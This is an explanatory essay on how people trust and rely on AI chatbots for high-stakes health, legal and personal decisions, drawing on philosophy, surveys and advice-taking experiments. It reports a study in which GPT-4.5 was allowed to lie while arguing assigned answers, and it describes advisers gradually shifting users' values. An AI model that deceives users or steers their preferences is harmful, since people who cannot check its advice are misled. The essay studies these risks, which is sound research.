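# Trust, Dependence and Epistemic Vulnerability in People Who Rely on AI Advisers for High-Stakes Personal Decisions

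## Trusting an adviser you cannot check

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that a person consults about what to believe or do. People have always asked others who might know better about their health, disputes, money and relationships, and many now ask AI advisers. About half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Most people who ask a chatbot for advice could not tell from the answer alone whether the advice is good.

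Suppose a woman gets the worst headache of her life at eleven at night, and it comes on within a minute. She describes it to a chatbot and asks whether it can wait until morning. In a calm, well-organised reply, the chatbot tells her it is probably a migraine and advises her to take a painkiller, lie down in a dark room and see a doctor if it persists. She goes to bed. Most headaches can wait, but a few that begin like this are caused by bleeding around the brain, which can be fatal if treatment is delayed overnight.

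Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at night whether she should go to hospital, and it tells her to go to bed. If she acts on the advice, that is *reliance*, whatever she feels about it. *Trust* is an attitude, in which she expects the adviser to serve her interests in a matter where she could be harmed. She may have one without the other. If she has no car and nobody is awake to ask, she might follow the advice despite doubting it. She might also think well of the chatbot and still ring for an ambulance. She overrelies if the advice is wrong and she follows it, and she underrelies if the chatbot correctly tells her to go to hospital and she stays in bed.

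She is also *epistemically vulnerable*, meaning that she is exposed to harm because her belief rests on a source she cannot assess. This is true even if the chatbot happens to be right. *Dependence* takes more than one night to develop, because it is lasting reliance in which a person no longer decides, or feels able to decide, without the adviser.

### Why deferring to experts is reasonable

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that telling someone like her to think for herself is often bad advice. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

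Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for some proposition *p*, and a layperson, B, who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, chiefly that A has carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. These reasons are about A and do not strengthen the case for *p* itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief in *p* is rational all the same, even if B could never have conducted the inquiry and would not understand its results. A person who insisted on intellectual independence in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig accepts that, as a consequence, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then diagnose himself.

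The weak point in relying on experts is choosing one. Hardwig admits that he might suspect his doctor of incompetence but would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm it. He can ask other doctors, but then he has to rely on them. He also allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument regardless of who made it.

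Some of this supports the woman with the headache. Hardwig points out that a layperson who mistakenly picks a lesser expert still gets a better opinion than their own, and at eleven at night her own guess may be the only alternative. But his argument depends on someone at the end of the chain having done the inquiry. Is a chatbot in that position?

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next given the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers set these probabilities by first training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further on example answers and on scores from people or automatic graders, so that replies like those that score well become more likely. Many current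 chatbots also generate a long stretch of reasoning before the reply, and many can search the web and add what they find to the text they continue from.

All this has made the answers much more accurate than they were a few years ago, but users still have no way to see which ones are accurate. Among people, ease with medical vocabulary is at least weak evidence of medical training, since it takes years to acquire. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, so a mistaken paragraph about migraine can be as fluent as a correct one. Developers can train a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, and some hedges do carry information, but users have no independent way of knowing which ones do.

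The user of a chatbot is not in quite the same position as Hardwig's layperson. People who did the relevant inquiry wrote much of the text behind the answer, but the answer need not follow any one of them, and none of them has considered this user's case. A better reason to rely on the answer would be evidence that the system gets questions of this kind right at a known rate when ordinary people ask them. That is more like the reason we have for believing a thermometer than the reason we have for believing a doctor. It can be a perfectly good reason, but few users have such evidence.

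### What trust adds to reliance

The modern discussion of the difference between trust and reliance starts with the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their good will. She imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local store, but who may have no choice except to keep buying there. They can count on the new security guards to deter poisoners and on the owner's concern for profit, but they are then relying only on the poisoners' fear and the owner's self-interest. Her other example is Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained that he had let them down.

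Baier's first approximation defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The person who trusts gives someone an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they will not take it, which is why a breach of trust hurts in a way that a failed prediction does not. Later writers often treat betrayal as the mark of all broken trust, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that the trusting can be betrayed "or at least let down". The milder phrase is useful here because a person misled by a chatbot may well feel let down without believing that anything set out to wrong them.

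Baier also analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and B has discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, even if the babysitter meant well. Most of what a patient gives a doctor is discretion to decide which questions to ask and which remote possibilities not to mention. Someone who takes a symptom to a chatbot leaves the same choices to the system. An omission is harder to notice than a mistake, because the woman with the headache cannot tell that a warning is missing when she did not know to expect one.

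Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, reports the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor simply for their professionalism, without expecting good will. Katherine Hawley's account, which Nguyen also describes, replaces good will with commitment. To trust people is to believe they have committed to doing something and to rely on them to do it. These accounts fit professional advice better than Baier's does, but they still apply only to someone who can be bound by a duty.

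### Whether a machine can be a proper object of trust

On any of these accounts, a chatbot looks like the wrong sort of thing to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues this in detail against a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. Ryan accepts that a person can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but calls this only reliance, because the system has no feelings towards the user and nobody can hold it responsible. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from Baier's premise, because a clinician can have good will towards a patient and an AI system cannot. According to the survey of the debate in *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), some philosophers go further and call talk of trusting artefacts a category mistake.

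Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a machine trustworthy encourages people to think of it as a person and draws attention away from the companies that built it and the people who deploy it. Ryan was writing about systems with narrow tasks, before general-purpose chatbots were widely used, but the argument rests on machines lacking feelings and responsibility, and being able to do more tasks doesn't give them either. If anything, the worry about treating machines as people is stronger when the machine can hold a conversation.

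Nguyen disagrees, or at least denies that the orthodox accounts cover everything. Climbers trust a rope, and walkers trust the ground, though after an earthquake they say they no longer can. Trust of this kind is an *unquestioning attitude*, in which a person relies on a thing and has stopped thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of holes relies on the ground at every step but does not trust it. Nguyen argues that people feel something close to betrayal when a trusted object fails, because they had made it part of their own thinking and acting, as they do with their memory or their hands. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people do trust inanimate objects but, as the title indicates, thinks they shouldn't.

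A middle position has appeared with chatbots whose makers present them as more than tools. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have the commitments or obligations that would make it trustworthy, but accepts that standards of honesty apply to an AI system that people treat as an appropriate target of trust. Its example is a proposal for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Ryan asks whether a machine can deserve trust. He does not deny that people trust machines, but he calls that trust misplaced. People can trust something that does not deserve it, and their attitude is what matters for understanding what they do. Nguyen's account is more useful here because it identifies when the danger arises, which is when the user stops checking. Ryan's account is a better guide to who should answer for the harm.

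### What makes a decision high-stakes

Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe can make the soup and find out the same day whether the recipe was good. Users can rarely test medical or legal advice so quickly. They cannot judge its quality when they receive it, for the reasons Hardwig gives, and often cannot judge it afterwards either.

*Ground-truth feedback* means learning later, from a source other than the adviser, whether the advice was correct. If the woman wakes up well, she learns that she did not have a bleed, but not that the advice was sound, since the adviser might have said the same thing to someone who did have one. An employee who accepts a settlement on a chatbot's recommendation gives up the claim and will almost never find out what a tribunal would have awarded. When feedback does come, it may come years later and be hard to separate from the effects of everything that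 happened in between.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. A missed deadline can end a good legal claim, and a person cannot unsign an admission. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. An unnecessary trip to hospital wastes a night, but a patient who delays going when they need care can die. An adviser's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends heavily on which answers are wrong.

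Users may also have nobody to turn to after a mistake. In England and Wales, a solicitor's client is protected by professional oversight and an established complaints process. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* (2026) warns that somebody who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither. The Board also reports that about 32% of adults there who have a legal problem get no professional help, and for them the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no adviser.

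### How many people ask

The best recent figures on health come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) offered respondents eight reasons for using a chatbot and counted anyone who chose at least one. An earlier Pew survey, reported in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), asked about medical advice as one item in a general list. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked in late winter about use over the past year, and in May KFF (2026) asked a new sample how often they used chatbots for this purpose. On law, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026), by the British reform group JUSTICE, asked people about disputes they had actually had. On personal matters, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* reports a survey from the Oxford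 Internet Institute.

| Survey | People asked | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| | | To find the cause of symptoms | 25% |
| | | To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Medical advice | 20% |
| | | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Physical or mental health, past year | 32% |
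| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 US adults | Health, at least monthly | 29% |
| JUSTICE, December 2025 to January 2026 | 1,428 people with a legal dispute in the past two years | Help with that dispute | 16.3% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular UK users of language models | Personal and emotional support | 31% |

The gap between Pew's 20% and its 34% is probably due more to the questions than to four months of growth, since a list of eight prompts helps people remember. Use has grown over the longer term, though, as KFF's monthly figure was 17% in June 2024. The last row, unlike the others, covers only regular users, so it cannot be compared with Pew's 10% of all adults. The available breakdown by topic that includes money comes from a company, the price-comparison firm Uswitch. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults it commissioned in July 2026, 15% had asked a chatbot for financial advice, 8% for legal advice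 and 8% for relationship advice.

Most people who consult a chatbot also use other sources. In the JUSTICE sample, only 6% of chatbot users had no other source, and the average user drew on 3.7. But they were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). In KFF's winter poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. The people least able to get a second opinion are those who gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI. They made up about a fifth of all AI health users in the poll, and about a third of those with household incomes under $40,000.

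The surveys also support the distinction between trust and reliance. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past month, but only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of such advice. At least 10% of recent users therefore skipped a visit without strong trust. By contrast, participants in a small study by Yun and Bickmore (2025) trusted their various online sources about equally, but only 30 of the 63 who used chatbots followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites.

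In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults said they were not confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Among those who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident that they could. These frequent users may have learned to spot errors, or they may not have found out about the errors they missed.

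## How researchers measure whether reliance is justified

A survey can show how confident people are that they would notice a chatbot's mistakes, but not whether they actually would. To find that out, a researcher has to know the right answer and what each person thought before seeing the advice. When someone ends up with the right answer, the advice may have corrected a mistake or only confirmed what they already believed.

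### A first answer, then advice, then a final answer

The usual experiment is the judge-advisor system, which *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* traces to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. One person, the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and can then revise their own. The adviser can be another participant, the average of several people or an algorithm. Researchers mostly ask for quantities they can look up, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities.

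When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a man in a dispute with his former employer thinks he has a 20% chance of winning. A chatbot puts it at 60%, and he settles on 50%. He has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it. If the chatbot had also put his chances at 20%, the formula would divide by zero, so it cannot measure the effect of advice that matches a person's initial estimate.

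*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Many researchers take 0.5 as the rational figure, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel out some of the error in each. By that standard people give advice too little weight, but the standard only makes sense if judge and adviser are about equally accurate. Someone who knows nothing about employment law, for example, should move most of the way towards a good lawyer's estimate.

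The researchers' description of the adviser was the best predictor of the weight judges gave to advice. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for descriptions that suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that perceived accuracy matters and actual accuracy does not. Their evidence that actual accuracy doesn't matter is weak. They could establish it for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the model that compared the predictors, and when they tested it alone, it did predict how far judges moved.

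An average weight can also mislead. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people often either decline advice or adopt it outright. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. So a mean of 0.4 could come from ten people who each moved two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or from four who adopted it and six who ignored it. Some decisions, such as whether to go to hospital tonight, don't allow a compromise.

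The larger problem is that the formula does not include the correct answer. The man with a weight of 0.75 has done well if his chances are close to 60% and badly if they are close to 20%, but his weight is the same in both cases.

### Counting the mistakes corrected and the right answers lost

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios for questions with a right answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person corrects a wrong first answer after getting correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person keeps a correct first answer despite getting wrong advice. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

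Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a symptom needs same-day care, and sees an AI's answer to each before deciding.

| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 50 | 68 |

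This person's relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%. Their accuracy rises from 50 to 68, a net gain of 18, because they corrected 30 mistakes but gave up 12 correct judgements. The AI alone was right 70 times, so they would have done slightly better by copying it every time. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This person does not meet that standard, but keeping three more of their own right answers would have taken them to 71, enough to meet it.

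Researchers can also check how often the person switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. They switched 75% of the time when the advice was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. The 15-point gap is a fair measure of how well they could tell right advice from wrong.

The same calculation casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues interpret their own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But these participants switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of the cases where their own first answer was right, almost as often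 as they switched to right advice when their first answer was wrong. They could have produced almost the same figures by siding with the AI at random in about three disagreements out of ten. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance barely changed, so the gap between switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice grew to about 8 points. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) scored 64.3% and 64.6% on the two measures, a gap of about 29 points.

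Both ratios ignore the bottom half of the table, where the person and the AI agree. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the person then keeps their answer, an observer cannot tell whose judgement they relied on. An older method counts every decision, so it classifies the ten cases in which both were wrong as overreliance, even though the AI changed nothing. By that method, the person followed right advice in 60 of 70 cases (86%) and rejected wrong advice in 8 of 30 (27%), so they look more deferential than the two ratios suggest. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer's. The remaining two classified all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence was good or bad. Results from different studies are therefore often not comparable,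 even when they are all labelled "overreliance".

Leaving out cases of agreement can hide a chatbot's influence. Suppose the woman with the sudden headache already thought it was a migraine, and the chatbot agreed. In an experiment, she would be counted as someone who was going to be wrong anyway. But at home she might have rung a friend or an out-of-hours doctor if the chatbot had not confirmed her view. Many people also ask a chatbot before forming a view, so they have no first answer to keep or abandon.

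The conditions in most of this research are also unlike a frightening night at home. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, often doing tasks that had little to do with what they knew or cared about. Seven of the studies simulated the AI. The ratios are useful for comparing adviser designs, but they are an unreliable basis for predicting how often people come to harm.

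### When an answer is worth checking

The ratios give all mistakes equal weight. Suppose each of the 30 corrected mistakes in the table would have wasted £100 on an unnecessary appointment, while each of the 12 lost judgements delayed treatment and did £1,000 worth of harm. Then the advice saved £3,000 and cost £12,000, leaving the person £9,000 worse off even though their accuracy rose by 18 points.

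One way to avoid such losses is to check the advice before acting on it, but checking takes time and sometimes money. It pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the advice contains an error that the check would catch, *L* is the loss that the error would cause, and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a chatbot is wrong to say a headache can wait and that a call to a nurse would reveal this. If the harm is equivalent to losing £200,000, the call is worth £2,000 on average, and it should be made even if it costs £10 in time and trouble. Now suppose the chatbot recommends a restaurant, with a 30% chance of a bad meal that a check would prevent and £20 at stake. Checking is worth £6, so it is not worth spending £10 on. The restaurant advice is thirty times as likely to contain an error worth catching, and it is still the headache advice that needs the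 check.

*p* can be lower than the adviser's error rate. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time but the nurse would catch only half of its errors, *p* is 0.5%. If the woman would go to bed whatever the nurse told her, *p* is zero and the call is a waste of time. Chu and Huang (2026) worked through many such cases exactly in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, although their decision-makers were AI models working with imperfect partners. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Across one group of scenarios, the models bought 108 tests that were not worth the price, including 61 that would have been useless even if free.

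People seem to respond to stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth more to them, such as when they are trying to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet. But someone consulting an AI adviser has to guess *p*, and often *L* as well. A woman who has never heard of bleeding around the brain will think the worst outcome is a bad night's sleep, and by her own estimate she is right not to ring anyone.

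### Why trust scores are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "I think I can trust the AI" than to observe whether they rely on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is the classic account of why the answers may not match what people do. It discusses autopilots and factory controls, with examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

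In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and intention leads to use. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may be so confident in their own skill that they don't bother.

They also separate three aspects of the match between trust and a system's ability. *Calibration* is how well the overall level of trust matches that ability, *resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in it, and *specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and occasions or to the system as a whole. The person in the table might know that the AI is right 70% of the time and that they are right 50% of the time. Their trust would be calibrated, but if that is all they know, the best they can do is copy the AI every time and score 70%. To do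 better, they need to know which answers to doubt, and a questionnaire that produces one trust score for "the AI" will not show whether they do.

Studies disagree about how closely trust scores correlate with behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores and how often they followed the AI, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. But it also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within its separate explanation conditions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found no significant correlation between trust and reliance in participants' overall decisions. On one part of the task, identifying a source of carbohydrate, people with higher trust followed the AI more when it was wrong but not when it was right.

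The strongest evidence on the other side is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer. But the researchers calculated these correlations from averages, after grouping decisions by the user's latest trust rating, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Trust can therefore predict a group's average behavior very well and still predict one person's decisions poorly. Higher trust also did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI. They overrelied more when trust was high and underrelied more when it was low.

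Part of the mismatch between trust and reliance comes from grouping different attitudes together as "trust." Of the kinds of trust measured in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people relied on it. People also rely on advisers for reasons other than trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI answers even though they complained of shallow reasoning and invented facts in them. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. The study's explanation is that asking an AI is socially easier.

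People who trust a chatbot may not check its answers any less than people who don't. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly daily users, and found a correlation of 0.01 between saying they trusted the chatbot's answers and saying they double-checked them before acting. This is weak evidence about actual checking, because Pyae used one question for each and did not observe what users did. Records of real conversations are also limited evidence because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they contain what users typed next but very little about what they believed or later did.

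Questionnaires still have some use. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a validated three-question scale predicts whether people intend to rely on a system. But a high score is desirable only if the system is trustworthy enough to justify it.

### Decisions that may have no right answer

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires knowing which answers were right, as does claiming that a person's trust is well calibrated. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many of the decisions people now bring to AI systems have no known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, and the hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury.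 By the usual measure, the hiker relied appropriately on correct advice.

Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory to explain what went wrong. In a *small-world* problem, the options, possible outcomes and the person's goals are settled, so the person only has to choose. In a *large-world* problem, some of these are unknown or still open. The hiker could have waited, turned back or looked for higher ground, but the tool's answer didn't mention these options. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for small-world problems, but argue that researchers treat large-world problems as small-world ones so that they have something to score.

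The hiker is not the best case for the objection, though, because which path had more shelter was a matter of fact, and a better tool could have reported it. The measure failed here because it scored the answer to the wrong question, a serious fault but one researchers can fix.

The objection applies more to some of the decisions people take to chatbots than to others. The deadline for filing a legal claim has a right answer, so the two ratios work as intended. Advice about the headache is a little harder to assess. A scan will show whether there was a bleed, but advice to go to hospital can be right even if the scan is clear, because it has to be judged on what could be known when it was given. Researchers can therefore ask doctors to agree beforehand on how urgent each case is. Advice about an offer to settle a dispute is harder still to assess, because no court rules on a settled claim.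 But if a chatbot gives a 60% chance of success to hundreds of claims that do go to court, researchers can check whether about 60% of them succeed.

A parent might ask the chatbot whether to accept a promotion that would mean less time with their children. Questions about the salary, hours and commute have right answers, and the chatbot can get them wrong. But two well-informed parents could reasonably make different choices, and no later event would prove either mistaken. Benk and Sokol are right about this kind of choice, and refining the ratios will not help determine whether relying on the chatbot was justified.

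Researchers can measure weight of advice, or how far people move towards the advice they receive, even when a question has no right answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot changes people's moral opinions, but measuring the change cannot show whether it was for the better. This limit matters because people may be easiest to influence on questions without a right answer. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues combined, participants who had no information about how good the adviser was moved 35% of the way towards advice on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The second group includes forecasts whose outcomes would eventually be known, so the 55% figure does not reflect only matters of opinion.

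Another approach is to judge advice by how well it fits the person's own values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons they cared less about. The second argued from the values they cared about most but recommended the other option. The third matched them on both. Participants most often said they would consult the second (40% of choices), which suggests that advice that agrees with a person's likely decision is not always the advice they want. But participants did not have to live with the results, and the adviser they preferred may not be the one that would have helped them decide well.

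An AI adviser may also change the preferences and goals by which its advice is later judged, as Benk and Sokol point out. If a month of conversations leaves the parent caring more about their career, the advice to take the promotion will fit their values well, and it would be rated as good advice on a questionnaire given at the end of the month.

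## How people learn, or fail to learn, when an AI adviser is wrong

Someone who cannot judge a single answer might still learn, over months of use, how often an adviser is wrong. For this to work with a chatbot, they have to find out about its mistakes and then adjust their reliance on it by roughly the right amount. Research from before chatbots suggested that people react too strongly to an algorithm's mistakes, but experiments with chatbots suggest that they often react too weakly, and hardly at all if nobody tells them about the mistakes.

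### Before and after the first mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result each time. The other groups saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then forecast ten more students' performance, after choosing whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

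The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People made 15–29% more error when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% more when they ranked US states by airline passengers. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first study, people with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among people who had watched it. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

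Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

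The two sets of results are compatible if we consider whether people had seen the algorithm perform before they chose. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were about indifferent. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record, and 66% of participants chose the algorithm's forecast over their own. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, so part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is people's high opinion of their own judgement. This can't explain all of the aversion, because in the last of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies the alternative was also another participant's forecast, and people were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform.

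Algorithm "aversion" and "appreciation" are not fixed preferences. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that many move towards the algorithm once they learn something about it.

The forecasting model's mistakes were also unusually easy to see. Its predictions of students' rankings missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants saw the size of each miss. People react more mildly to a generative AI tool that fails some tasks and completes others. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults a tool attempting ten diagrams and getting one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average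 bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagrams, and who wanted only to maximise average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. That person would have bid 20 cents less after seeing five errors than after seeing one, but participants' average bid was only 6 cents lower. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids down.

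### Five conversations with an unreliable chatbot

Unlike a forecast or a diagram, a chatbot can argue for its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether people learn how reliable such an adviser is.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many questions had an intuitive answer that was wrong. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial group, 19% got this right.

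Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. To give it a track record, they had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others did not. The instructions warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct.

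The last three columns of the table show how often participants switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Average confidence in own answer | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
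| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, chatbot adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without it the adviser's track record made no detectable difference. The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, so the students in them might have differed in some other way. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and saw the same pattern. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of people, and the one that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

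### Why the rates differ so much

After the adviser had made four mistakes that participants knew about, it still persuaded 61% of them on the final question in Experiment 1, but only 21% in Experiment 3. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose that question. Experiment 1 used one the participant was very unsure of, while Experiment 3 used the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser in Experiment 3 was therefore always arguing for a wrong answer to a participant who was almost certain of the right one.

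Jones and colleagues estimated how often someone would switch by chance as

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence at all is guessing and would switch half the time. At the average confidence in Experiment 1, 0.21, the formula gives about 40%. At 0.95, the average in Experiment 3, it gives about 3%. The discredited adviser therefore beat chance by about 21 points in Experiment 1 and 18 points in Experiment 3, which is a much smaller difference than the raw percentages suggest, although the second result was just short of statistical significance.

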